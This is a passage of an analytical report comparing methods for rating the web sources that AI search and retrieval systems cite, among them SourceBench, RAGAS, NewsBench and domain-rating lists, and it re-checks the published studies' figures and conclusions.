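Vetting happens when a document enters the collection, though, and the document can go out of date afterwards. A company that adds a new version of a manual without removing the old one has the same problem as the cook with the outdated page. A date on each passage would help, but none of the frameworks would use it in a score.

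The frameworks' developers did not use only vetted documents either, since RAGProbe's tests and RAGBench both include web pages. The point about vetted collections does not affect Jin and colleagues' criticism, because they are concerned with AI services that search the web, where nobody has chosen the pages in advance.

### Judges that notice a bad page

A language model can often tell that something is wrong with a passage. It may recognise sales talk or know that the advice is dangerous. It might then mark down a claim from a bad page even though its instructions do not mention source quality.

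This probably happens sometimes. The best judge that Tamber and colleagues tested may have relied on its own knowledge when it accepted true statements that an article did not mention. Such a judge might also reject a false statement that the passage does support. Faithfulness for the answer with "five days" would then be 2/4 = 0.50 instead of 0.75. The developer would conclude that the answer had departed from its passages, when it had followed a bad one. The score would also depend on whether the judge knew about rice.

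A passage is also a poor basis for judging a page. In preliminary tests, Jin and colleagues found that their judge scored pages much less accurately when they summarised the text or split it into passages, so they gave it the whole page. Even with the whole page, it was least accurate at rating how current a page was, with an average error of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. A RAGAS judge receives only the retrieved passages and does not rate their age. It also cannot distinguish the food agency's page from the content farm's, because the text is identical.

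### Criteria that developers write themselves

RAGAS lets developers add their own metrics, which is the best argument against the claim that it cannot rate sources. A developer can write a yes-or-no question, define a scale and a prompt, or write a rubric that describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge may answer a yes-or-no question several times, in which case the majority verdict counts.

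Some of these do not work for rating pages. In an older example in the documentation, the judge answers yes or no to whether the submission, meaning the system's answer, is "spreading fake information". The judge would have to decide from what it learned in training or from the retrieved passages, which may be the source of the error. The rubric metrics described in Ragas' *Rubric-Based Evaluation* take the question, the answer, the reference answer and the passages, so they are missing the same information as the built-in scores.

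The simplest kind of custom metric has no such limit because, according to Ragas, it accepts whatever inputs the developer passes to it. A developer could use one to measure source quality within RAGAS by giving the judge each cited page's full text, publisher, author and date, and asking it to rate the page from 1 to 5 as evidence about food safety. The food agency's page might get 5 and the undated blog 2.

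Developers can rate sources with RAGAS, but they would have to decide what makes a good source, collect details for which the standard test example has no field, and rate some pages by hand to check whether the judge model can be trusted. The library helps with this last step by reporting how often the judge's ratings agree with human ones. Two developers who did all this would probably end up with different scales, so a reader told only that a system was "evaluated with RAGAS" would not know which scale was used.

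The other frameworks are less adaptable. In RAGProbe, a developer could write a scenario whose criteria require the reply to cite an approved site, though this would work only for systems that show their links. ARES could in principle have a fourth judge for source quality, but the negative examples it generates are unrelated passages and contradictory answers, not bad pages. For RAGBench, someone would have to relabel the documents.

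### Is a correct answer enough?

Some people may not care about the cited page as long as the answer is right. If someone asks for the capital of Germany and the system answers "Berlin", a link to a bad page does no harm, so it is reasonable to score only the answer to questions like this.

A developer can score correctness only for questions with a known answer, such as those in a test set. Most questions that people ask an AI search service have no answer key. For these, the cited pages are the main evidence readers have for deciding whether to believe the answer. Jin and colleagues cite research which found that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they do not check them carefully, so a link to a poor page can make a wrong answer more convincing.

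Ratings of whole answers do not seem to capture how well the sources support them. Martin and colleagues had three people rate articles written from videos on a scale of 1 to 5, considering factuality, relevance and fluency, among other things. Rankings based on these ratings barely agreed with rankings based on whether the videos supported the articles' claims (Kendall's tau was between −0.06 and 0.23, depending on the rater). The test was small, with ten topics and three versions of one system, and it measured whether the videos supported the claims, not whether they were good sources. But if raters do not notice that an answer's claims lack support, they are unlikely to notice that the support comes from a poor page.

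A correct answer can also become wrong later if the page it cites is not kept up to date. Suppose the content farm's copy and the agency's page both say one day, and the agency later shortens its advice to twelve hours. A system that cites the agency will pick up the change the next time it fetches the page, while a system that cites the copy may repeat the old advice for years. Before the change, a test that scored only correctness would rate the two systems equally.

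## SourceBench and its eight ratings of a cited page

SourceBench rates the pages an answer links to, not the text of the answer. Jin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published it in February 2026. A developer supplies a question and a list of web addresses, and the software gives each page eight ratings from 1 to 5.

### From a question to a rated page

Jin and colleagues took 20 questions from each of five existing datasets, 100 in all. The datasets are HotpotQA, Pinocchios (claims to check), DebateQA (questions on which people disagree), a set of questions from the forum Quora, and a set of requests for shopping advice. One question asks for a short trench coat under $50, and another asks whether yoga can detoxify the body.

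SourceBench put the questions to eight language models with web search, to Google, and to Exa, Tavily and Gensee, three search tools built for AI applications. For the language models, it counted only the pages whose addresses appeared in the final answer, not pages the model had merely visited. For the AI search tools, it used the list each tool returned, and for Google the top five results. This gave 3,996 pages, or about three per question for each system. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a language model has already chosen among its search results and a search tool has not.

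The software then scrapes each page and passes the text to a judge, Alibaba's language model Qwen-Plus. The judge uses three prompts: one for the content, one for the date, author and publisher, and one for the layout. Each prompt describes the criteria for each rating and includes a few rated pages as examples.

| Rating | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | Answers the question fully | Irrelevant, or in the wrong language | 1.5 |
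| Factual accuracy | Cites primary sources for its claims | False, dangerous or debunked | 1.5 |
| Objectivity | Neutral, with several viewpoints | Hate speech or fear-mongering | 1.5 |
| Freshness | Updated in the past 6 to 12 months | Over ten years old and wrong as a result | 1 |
| Author accountability | Named author with credentials | Fake author | 1 |
| Ownership | Address, phone number and leadership shown | Signs of a shell company | 1 |
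| Domain authority | Government, university, major news site or established brand | Known scam or disinformation site | 1 |
| Layout clarity | No intrusive advertising | Overlays or malicious redirects | 1 |

Some of the ratings measure less than their names suggest. The judge cannot look anything up, so it rates factual accuracy from what it learned in training and whether the page cites evidence. A page with plausible but unsourced claims gets a 3 even if everything on it is true. Any page at a government or university address automatically gets a 5 for domain authority, which would include a student's personal page. The judge also doesn't see the page as a reader would, so it estimates the amount of advertising from traces in the text, such as the word "advertisement" or repeated links to shops.

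### Computing the weighted score

The three content ratings count 1.5 times each and the other five count once, so a page with eight 5s has a total of 47.5. The score is the page's total as a percentage of that:

Score = 100 × (1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + objectivity) + freshness + author + ownership + domain + layout) ÷ 47.5

GPT-5's average ratings were 3.923 for relevance, 4.772 for accuracy and 4.547 for objectivity, which add up to 13.242, or 19.863 after weighting. The other five averages were 4.490, 4.793, 4.433, 4.736 and 4.016, which add up to 22.468. The score is therefore 100 × 42.331 ÷ 47.5 = 89.1, which matches the published figure.

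The scale starts at 20, because the lowest possible rating is 1. A system with a score of 80 has an average rating of 4 out of 5.

A weighted average also lets good ratings make up for bad ones. A page that gets a 1 for accuracy and a 5 for everything else scores 41.5 ÷ 47.5, or 87.4%, which is higher than the average of every system except GPT-5. A page with false advice is a bad source for a cook who wants to avoid food poisoning, even if its layout is excellent.

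The rice pages illustrate both the strengths and the weaknesses of the score. The ratings in this table are invented, but they follow the published descriptions:

| Rating | Food agency, "one day" | Content farm, the same words | Recipe site, "five days" | Outdated agency page, "three days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Objectivity | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
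| Freshness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Author accountability | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ownership | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Domain authority | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Layout clarity | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Score** | **97.9** | **70.5** | **75.8** | **97.9** |

Unlike RAGAS, SourceBench gives the agency and the content farm different scores. But it scores the recipe site above the content farm, even though the recipe site's advice is wrong and the content farm's is right. If the judge missed the error and gave the recipe site a 3 for accuracy, the site's score would be 82.1.

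The outdated page scores as well as the current one if the agency's website gives it a recent date. The judge's instructions give priority to the date of the last update, so a page written in 2012 and updated in 2025 gets a 5 for freshness. That score makes sense if someone checked the advice in 2025, but many sites change the date after any edit, however minor.

### Results for twelve systems

The last column shows what share of a system's cited pages also appeared in the first five pages of Google's results.

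| System | Score | Content relevance | Domain authority | Also in Google's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.92 | 4.74 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 30% |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.44 | 4.10 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.24 | 4.18 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 37% |
| Exa | 80.1 | 3.65 | 4.24 | 45% |
| Google | 79.9 | 3.95 | 4.23 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.63 | 3.99 | 21% |
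| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 3.63 | 3.96 | 24% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.69 | 4.18 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 3.52 | 4.06 | 32% |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.55 | 4.16 | 55% |

GPT-5 had the highest average on six of the eight ratings. The exceptions were freshness and content relevance, where it came sixth, slightly behind Google. Its lead comes mainly from the kind of site it cites, and Jin and colleagues suspect that it screens sources for authority. They also write that it came first on all five types of question, but their table shows Grok ahead on the DebateQA questions, at 90.4 against 90.2.

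Ten of the twelve systems scored between 78 and 82. The third-ranked and last-ranked systems are 3.5 points apart, which is less than 0.2 of a point on the 1-to-5 rating scale. The type of question made a much larger difference. Tavily's sources scored 83.6 on DebateQA and 68.3 on HotpotQA. Across the systems, shopping questions led to current and accurate pages with cluttered layouts, while the Pinocchios questions led to authoritative pages that were often old.

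The ratings for author, ownership and domain tend to rise and fall together, as do the three content ratings. Author, ownership and domain make up 3 of the 9.5 units of weight, or almost a third of the score. Freshness had almost no correlation with any other rating. Jin and colleagues conclude that a page's age is unrelated to its other qualities. The correlation may also be low because the judge gets freshness wrong more often than any other rating, and random errors push correlations towards zero.

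SourceBench also infers that most good sources lie outside the results of a simple keyword search, because GPT-5 had the best sources and the smallest overlap with Google, while Tavily had the worst sources and the largest overlap. This pattern comes mostly from GPT-5. Across the eleven systems, the correlation between overlap and score is −0.55, but it weakens to −0.32 without GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the next smallest overlaps and still scored below Google itself.

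### A judge checked on 45 pages

Two graduate students rated 45 pages by hand, about 1 per cent of the total, and Jin and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with the students' average. They state that the judge stayed within 0.5 points on every rating, but their table contradicts this for three of the eight:

| Rating | Average error |
|---|---|
| Freshness | 0.91 |
| Content relevance | 0.56 |
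| Ownership | 0.54 |
| Objectivity | 0.50 |
| Layout clarity | 0.46 |
| Author accountability | 0.44 |
| Domain authority | 0.41 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.37 |

The table also gives an average of 0.20, although the eight errors average 0.52. The 0.20 is probably the error in a page's mean rating, since a rating that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Even 0.20 is about as large as the gap between the third system and the last. With over 300 pages per system, random errors should mostly cancel out, but errors in a consistent direction will not. For example, a judge that rates well-known brands too highly would favour whichever systems cite them.

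The true errors are probably larger, because Jin and colleagues used the same 45 pages to choose the examples in the judge's prompts. They do not report how often the two students agreed, so it is hard to know how much of the error comes from the judge. The students also refined the descriptions of the ratings while grading.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) provides some independent evidence on whether a language model can judge a site's authority. It had five open models rate web domains and compared the ratings with PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site. The strongest model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.74 when it rated one site at a time, whether or not it saw text from the page. When it rated ten sites together, the correlation was also 0.74 from the names alone, but fell to 0.63 when the model also saw the text.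 SourceBench avoids that problem by rating one page at a time. However, PageRank measures a site's prominence, and a prominent site can still be wrong.

### Do better sources go with better answers?

Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality strongly affects answer quality. They base this on the scores of nine systems that write answers (the eight language models and Gensee) on two of the five datasets.

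On HotpotQA, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. GPT-5 scored 18.3 per cent and GPT-4o 5.0 per cent. These percentages fit three attempts at each of about 20 questions, which would mean 11 correct answers for GPT-5 and 3 for GPT-4o. A right answer in different words counts as wrong, so the measure partly rewards brevity.

They then set these answers beside source scores calculated over all 100 questions, including the ones about trench coats and laptops. Their results by question type allow a fairer comparison, between the answers to HotpotQA questions and the sources for those same questions. These are the correlations that follow from the published figures:

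| Source scores used | All nine systems | Without GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| HotpotQA questions only | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Among the other eight systems, those that cited better sources did not tend to answer more of these questions correctly. GPT-5 may well have answered better because it is a stronger model, whatever it cited.

Jin and colleagues also report that author accountability correlated negatively with correct answers on HotpotQA. The averages in their table give a positive correlation of about 0.4, so their chart must use other data. With only nine systems, one or two can change the sign of the correlation.

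The DebateQA results are no clearer. One measure, perspective diversity, assesses how well an answer covers the different sides of a dispute, and Jin and colleagues write that source quality largely determines it. Its correlation with source scores is 0.62 in the expected direction when those scores cover all 100 questions, but only 0.17 when they cover just the DebateQA questions. On the DebateQA questions, Claude had the lowest source score of any system and the second-best perspective diversity. The other measure, dispute awareness, assesses whether an answer acknowledges that people disagree. GPT-5, Grok and Gensee had the highest source scores of the nine systems and the three lowest scores for dispute awareness.

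A better test is to change the sources and keep the model fixed. Yao and colleagues collected ten web pages for each of 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, mixing prominent sites with obscure ones. Answers were more accurate when a model first selected pages from the most authoritative sites than when it selected the most relevant or most useful pages. The researchers chose subjects on which obscure sites often mislead, so the benefit is probably smaller for ordinary questions.

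Good sources do not guarantee an accurate answer, either. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an evaluation of answers about the news, Claude had the highest average score for source quality, but 41 per cent of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with about 9 per cent of ChatGPT's.

### The DeepSeek experiment and a missing rating

Jin and colleagues ran one controlled experiment, which measured sources rather than answers. They connected two versions of DeepSeek 3.2, one that reasons before answering and one that does not, to the highest-scoring search tool, Gensee, and the lowest-scoring, Tavily. They report that the non-reasoning model with Gensee did best, and conclude that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it.

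The published lead was only 0.17 points. It disappears when the scores follow the formula that Jin and colleagues give for the main ranking:

| Set-up | Published score | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| No reasoning, Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning, Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning, Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |

Leaving the domain authority rating out of the sum but still dividing by 47.5 reproduces the published scores to within 0.01. The omission was probably a slip in a spreadsheet or script. It lowered the score of the reasoning model with Tavily most, because that set-up had the highest domain authority rating.

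With the rating restored, the two best set-ups are effectively tied. Better search added 6.4 points to the model without reasoning, and reasoning added 6.6 points to the model with weak search, so either change seems to help by itself. Using both scored lower than using either one. Jin and colleagues suggest that Gensee does some reasoning of its own, which may conflict with DeepSeek's. All four DeepSeek set-ups rank below last-placed Tavily in the published scores, but after the correction two of them rank above every other system except GPT-5.

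Reasoning can make up for weak search. In one example, a shopper wanted a laptop that met several requirements, and Tavily returned pages that each covered only one. The non-reasoning model used those pages as they were, while the reasoning model searched Tavily again for the missing requirements.

### Who makes the benchmark and who can check it

Yiying Zhang, the paper's last author, also works for GenseeAI, the company that makes Gensee, as the paper's first page discloses. Gensee came third and was the example of high-quality search in the DeepSeek experiment.

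Third place depends on how the scores are averaged. Gensee's overall score is higher than the average of its scores on the five types of question, probably because every page counts equally toward the overall score and some types produce more pages than others. If each type counts equally, GPT-4o moves up to third with 81.5 and Gensee drops to fourth with 81.1.

Jin and colleagues have released the code that collects, scrapes and rates pages. SourceBench's *Query Split Policy v1* makes 65 questions public, 13 of each type, which developers can use to test their own systems. The other 35 stay hidden so that nobody can tune a system to them.

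For an official place on the SourceBench leaderboard, a developer gives the team access to the system or sends its answers with their links, and the team does the rating. This stops developers from reporting inflated scores, but a group with a stake in one competitor then judges all the others. The hidden set is also small. At about three pages per question, a system's official score for one type of question would be based on seven questions and just over 20 pages.

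The leaderboard's code lists the same twelve systems and four DeepSeek set-ups as the paper. Newer models have replaced most of them, so the ranking is now mainly useful for demonstrating the method.

### What the ratings leave out

SourceBench never receives the answer, so it cannot check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. It would probably rate the university page on food poisoning highly, even though the rice answer cites that page for the wrong claim.

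This gap matters most for the system that came first. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten AI models with web search and checked 761,495 citations. Across all ten models, 5.1 per cent of citations were to a source whose purpose conflicts with what the user wants, such as an advertisement cited for a factual question. In 27.1 per cent, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, and in 30.6 per cent, the sentence misrepresented its source.

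GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0 per cent of its citations, which fits its high score on SourceBench, but it misrepresented the source in 42.3 per cent. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1 per cent of its citations and misrepresented the source in 12.3 per cent. A benchmark that rates only the cited pages would put GPT-5 far ahead of Claude Haiku, although the pages GPT-5 cites more often fail to support its sentences.

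This study used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, as its judge, but checked it more thoroughly than SourceBench checked its own. Three people labelled 200 examples for each part of the task, and Cohen's kappa between the judge and their majority verdict was 0.79 to 0.88. Some of the apparent misrepresentation may come from pages the software captured incompletely, because a claim from the missing text would look invented.

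Seo and colleagues also object to rating a source without considering the question's subject. They use a grid of ten subjects and six types of publication, in which a personal blog may be acceptable for everyday cooking but not for medicine. SourceBench considers the question when it rates relevance, and to some extent freshness, but it gives a blog the same rating for domain authority whatever the question is about. The undated blog is a reasonable source for the rice question if the question counts as cooking, but not if it counts as food poisoning.

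SourceBench's averages also depend on how many pages a system cites. In Seo and colleagues' data, answers with more citations had a larger share of unsuitable sources (31 per cent, up from 22) but misrepresented their sources less often (28 per cent, down from 35). A system could therefore raise its score by citing one excellent page and leaving most of its claims without a source.

Some pages never reach the judge. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58 per cent of the addresses the models cited, and forums were especially likely to block their software. SourceBench's code also sets aside the pages it rejects. If it cannot retrieve pages from the same sites, systems that cite many forum posts will look better than they should.

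## Domain ratings and expert review of the sources AI answers cite

SourceBench has a language model read and rate every cited page. Other researchers rely more on human judgement. Some look up each cited site in a list that professional raters have compiled. Others ask experts to review the sources, and may then calibrate a model on the experts' labels so it can rate thousands more.

### How a website gets its rating

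Most domain rating lists cover news outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check rates them for factual reporting and political bias. A human editor approves every rating, and the site advises researchers to apply the ratings only to whole outlets. NewsGuard, a company, scores sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether they correct errors and separate news from opinion. A score below 60 marks a site as unreliable, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* uses the same cut-off.

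In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) combined six such lists into one score for each of 11,520 domains. Many domains were missing from most of the lists, so they estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the single scale that captures the most variation in the ratings. This scale, PC1, accounts for 68 per cent of the variation. It runs from 0 for Natural News to 1 for Reuters, with the *New York Times* at 0.86, Fox News at 0.53 and Breitbart at 0.30.

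The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them. By Lin and colleagues' counts, at least 1,800 of the domains were rated only by NewsGuard, so their PC1 scores must rest on estimates.

### Credibility rates for chat assistants

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. Each assistant received each claim in six wordings, three phrased as if from a user who wanted to check the claim and three as if from a user who believed it.

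Their software took the domain of each cited link and looked it up in the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, which covered about 8,000 domains. Vykopal and colleagues added some categories of their own, counting government sites and research publications as credible, social media as mixed and known disinformation sites as low. They then calculated two rates:

Credibility rate = sources rated "mostly factual" or better ÷ classified sources

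Non-credibility rate = sources rated "low", "very low" or "satire" ÷ classified sources

| Assistant | Credibility rate | Non-credibility rate | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

GPT-5's non-credibility rate was only 2 per cent, but it cited so many sources that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. In conversations about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 such sources, roughly three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o's non-credibility rate varied slightly with the user's wording, from 1.8 per cent when the user wanted to check the claim to 2.7 per cent when the user believed it.

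GPT-5 reasoned at length in about 10 per cent of its conversations. Its credibility rate was 85.8 per cent in those and 69.8 per cent in the rest. The reasoning may have helped, but GPT-5 selected when to use it, so those conversations may have been about claims for which good sources were easier to find. The results describe the assistants as they were in the second half of 2025.

### Sites that nobody has rated

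Vykopal and colleagues say in their main text that they exclude sites without a rating, but the formula in their appendix gives these sites a score of 0, the same as a mixed site. If the software counted unrated sites in the denominator, they would lower both rates.

Suppose an answer cites ten sites, of which six are credible, one is non-credible, one is mixed and two are unrated. If the unrated sites are excluded, the credibility rate is 6/8 = 75 per cent and the non-credibility rate is 1/8 = 12.5 per cent. If they are included, the rates are 60 and 10 per cent. Whether to include them matters most for Qwen Chat, which cited the largest share of unrated sources. In the published results, 13 to 27 per cent of sources count as neither credible nor non-credible, depending on the assistant, and the rates do not separate mixed sources from unrated ones.

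Other studies have larger gaps in their ratings. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found a Media Bias/Fact Check rating for only 20.8 per cent of ordinary Google results and 18.7 per cent of the sources in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results. Coverage is better when a study looks only at news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found scores for 71.5 per cent of the cited news domains, and those domains received 80.8 per cent of the news citations. Yang labelled the rest "unknown quality", so readers can see how many are unrated.

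### Are the sources in AI Overviews better than ordinary results?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used PC1 to compare the two in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. For each link, their software first looked for a score for that part of the site. If there was none, it tried the exact host name, then removed subdomains one by one until it found a match. As a result, facebook.com/news scores 0.833, while the rest of Facebook scores 0.407.

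The average score was 0.732 for the cited links and 0.611 for all links on the first page of results. Only 60.4 per cent of the cited links and 48.6 per cent of the first-page links had a score, and Xu and colleagues did not estimate scores for the rest.

The missing scores probably do not change which group is ahead. If unrated links had the same average quality in both groups, the cited links would lead by between 0.027 (if that average was 1) and 0.145 (if it was 0). The first page would lead only if its unrated links were clearly better than the unrated cited links, for instance averaging 0.67 against 0.50. That is unlikely, since many of the unrated links lead to social media.

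The choice of first-page links matters more. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison query by query, using only the highest-ranked results:

| First-page links compared | AI Overview | First page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

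Someone who clicked on the top result would therefore have reached a slightly better site than the average one in the AI Overview. The advantage of the AI Overviews comes from the lower part of the results page, which has many links to social media. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit supplied 49.9 per cent of all first-page links but only 14.2 per cent of the cited ones. When Xu and colleagues kept only sites that also appear on one of the lists behind PC1, the difference in PC1 fell to 0.008, probably because that list leaves out the platforms. Lin and colleagues had excluded Facebook and YouTube from their analyses because these platforms are not usually considered news sites.

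Aral and colleagues found the opposite, that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues suggest that the broad categories used in that study hid differences between sites. But AI Overviews still scored higher, by 0.106, when they checked with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, so the scale does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. The two studies also used different queries at different times. About half of Xu and colleagues' trending queries were about sport, while Aral and colleagues used a fixed set of benchmark questions and had ratings for only about a fifth of the links.

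The pages that AI Overviews cite did less well in a study that checked individual pages for health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Their software checked each page against six criteria based on two established checklists for health websites, such as whether the page names an author with credentials, gives references, shows its dates and discloses who funds it. The pages that AI Overviews cited scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of the six criteria. In the table above, AI Overviews also lose their lead when compared with the top five. The software agreed with human coders on 84 per cent of 174 judgements. But the criteria concern how openly a page presents itself, so a page can meet all six and still contain false information.

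### Reviewers who flag each source

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people examined the cited sources. The study tested Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's referendum on reopening accession talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles written between 2011 and 2013 and once by searching the web.

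Five reviewers marked the answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as accuracy and language. Separately, they flagged any cited source they considered unfit. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but a vetted article only as outdated.

A reviewer judged at least one source unfit in 65 of 187 web answers (35 per cent) and in 16 of 262 answers from the vetted articles (6 per cent). The reasons differed, so these figures do not measure the same problem. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers mostly objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports of a source that the system could have cited directly.

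About 10 per cent of the 1,088 cited web sources were flagged, but answers cited nearly six sources each on average, so over a third of answers included at least one flagged source. Instructions to the model did little to prevent this. In a separate experiment, listing trusted sites in the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12 to 21 per cent.

The vetted articles had a different weakness, as they did not cover many of the questions. Reviewers judged that 91.5 per cent of the answers from the web addressed the question, compared with 48.5 per cent of those from vetted articles. When the vetted articles lacked enough information, the answer usually stated this. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87 per cent of those from vetted articles publishable with minor edits, compared with 72 per cent of those from the web.

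The reviewers were social science students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, with a background in European affairs. Their flags are individual opinions. More than one person reviewed 82 of the 449 answers, but two reviewers both flagged a source in only six of these, too few to estimate how often they would agree.

### A judge calibrated on expert labels

For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they assess sources. Specialists labelled examples using the resulting guidelines, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Wilde and colleagues then had a model, GPT-5.2, apply the experts' standards. They refined its instructions on about 230 labelled examples and tested it on about 150 new ones.

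For each source in an answer, the judge assigns one of six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial content or informal) and decides whether the source is a state-controlled media outlet. Under the guidelines, Russia's RT, China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera are state-controlled, but the BBC and Deutsche Welle, which receive public money and are editorially independent, are not.

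A fixed formula turns the types and the flag into a score from 0 to 100. Wilde and colleagues do not publish its weights, so readers cannot tell whether citing one state-controlled outlet lowers an answer's score more than citing three blogs.

An answer without sources receives no score rather than a zero. This could matter a lot for health questions. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, 17.6 per cent of the AI Overviews on high-risk questions cited nothing, compared with 6.4 per cent on low-risk ones. The score therefore leaves out the answers that give readers the least to check.

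The experts applied the guidelines fairly consistently. On the test examples, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for state control. The judge's F1 against the experts' final labels was 0.95 for state control. For source type it was 0.81 when common types counted more and 0.75 when all six counted equally, so the judge was probably less reliable on the rarer types. These results show that the judge sorts sources much as the experts do, but not whether an expert would agree with the score out of 100.

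Wilde and colleagues put about 3,100 prompts to four models in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 81.5, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 78.8, GPT-5.5 with 74.3 and Grok 4.3 with 73.7. Forum AI, which runs the benchmark, reports that about 15 per cent of all answers and 35 per cent of answers on foreign policy cited a state-controlled outlet.

### Good sources and good answers

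A developer might hope that an ordinary check of the answer would reveal bad sources. Einarsson and colleagues tested this by comparing the web answers that had a flagged source with those that did not:

| Criterion | With a flagged source | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90% | 93% |
| Keeps to an appropriate scope | 90% | 95% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 73% | 83% |
| Contains no hallucinations | 84% | 92% |
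| Cites relevant sources | 33% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 47% | 81% |

The differences in the first four rows were not statistically significant, and Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency and topical fit do not indicate whether the sources are sound. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the answers with flagged sources did slightly worse in all four rows, and a test on fewer than 200 answers can easily miss a difference of 8 or 10 points. Still, a reviewer who checked only how well an answer read would have passed most of the answers with bad sources. Reviewers did catch much of the problem in their judgement on publication, but they had just examined the sources.

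The other studies also found that better sources did not reliably come with better answers. In NewsBench, Gemini ranked second and Grok last for both source quality and accuracy, but Claude, which had the best sources, ranked third for accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims in AI Overviews, and concluded that this was largely independent of how credible the sites were. Agnoli and colleagues graded AI Overviews against criteria written by doctors and found that the accuracy of the answers was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them.

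A source can support a claim without being credible, and a credible source may not support the claim, so Vykopal and colleagues measured support and credibility together. A model split each answer into claims and checked whether any cited source supported each claim, then whether a credible one did. For GPT-5, 84.5 per cent of claims had support from at least one cited source, and 75.5 per cent had support from a credible one. For Perplexity, the figures were 86.0 and 81.1 per cent.

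Subtracting the share of claims with credible support from the share with any support should give the share that rest only on mixed, unrated or unreliable sites, but the measurement is too noisy for the result to be exact. For Qwen Chat's answers about health, 80.8 per cent of claims had credible support but only 77.3 per cent had any support, which should be impossible. The model checking the claims assessed the two kinds of support separately, so it probably found evidence in one check that it missed in the other.

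### A weak page on a good site

A domain rating applies equally to every page on a site, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the pages are rarely equally good. In an invented example, a reader's column on the website of a newspaper with a PC1 score of 0.90 states, without a source, that cooked rice keeps for five days. A page on a food microbiologist's personal website, which is on none of the lists, recommends one day, explains why and links to the research.

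The table also includes the method from *DREAM* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports. *DREAM* has a language model rate every cited site from 1 to 10, so it doesn't need a list that might leave some sites out.

| Method | Column in the newspaper | Microbiologist's page |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility rate, unrated sites excluded | Credible | Not counted |
| Credibility rate, unrated sites included | Credible | Lowers the rate |
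| Average PC1 score | 0.90 | Not counted |
| Model rating of the site, as in DREAM | Probably 7 or 8 | Probably 1 to 3 |
| Source type in NewsBench | Probably journalistic | Probably informal |
| Expert who reads the page | Probably flags it | Depends on the expert |

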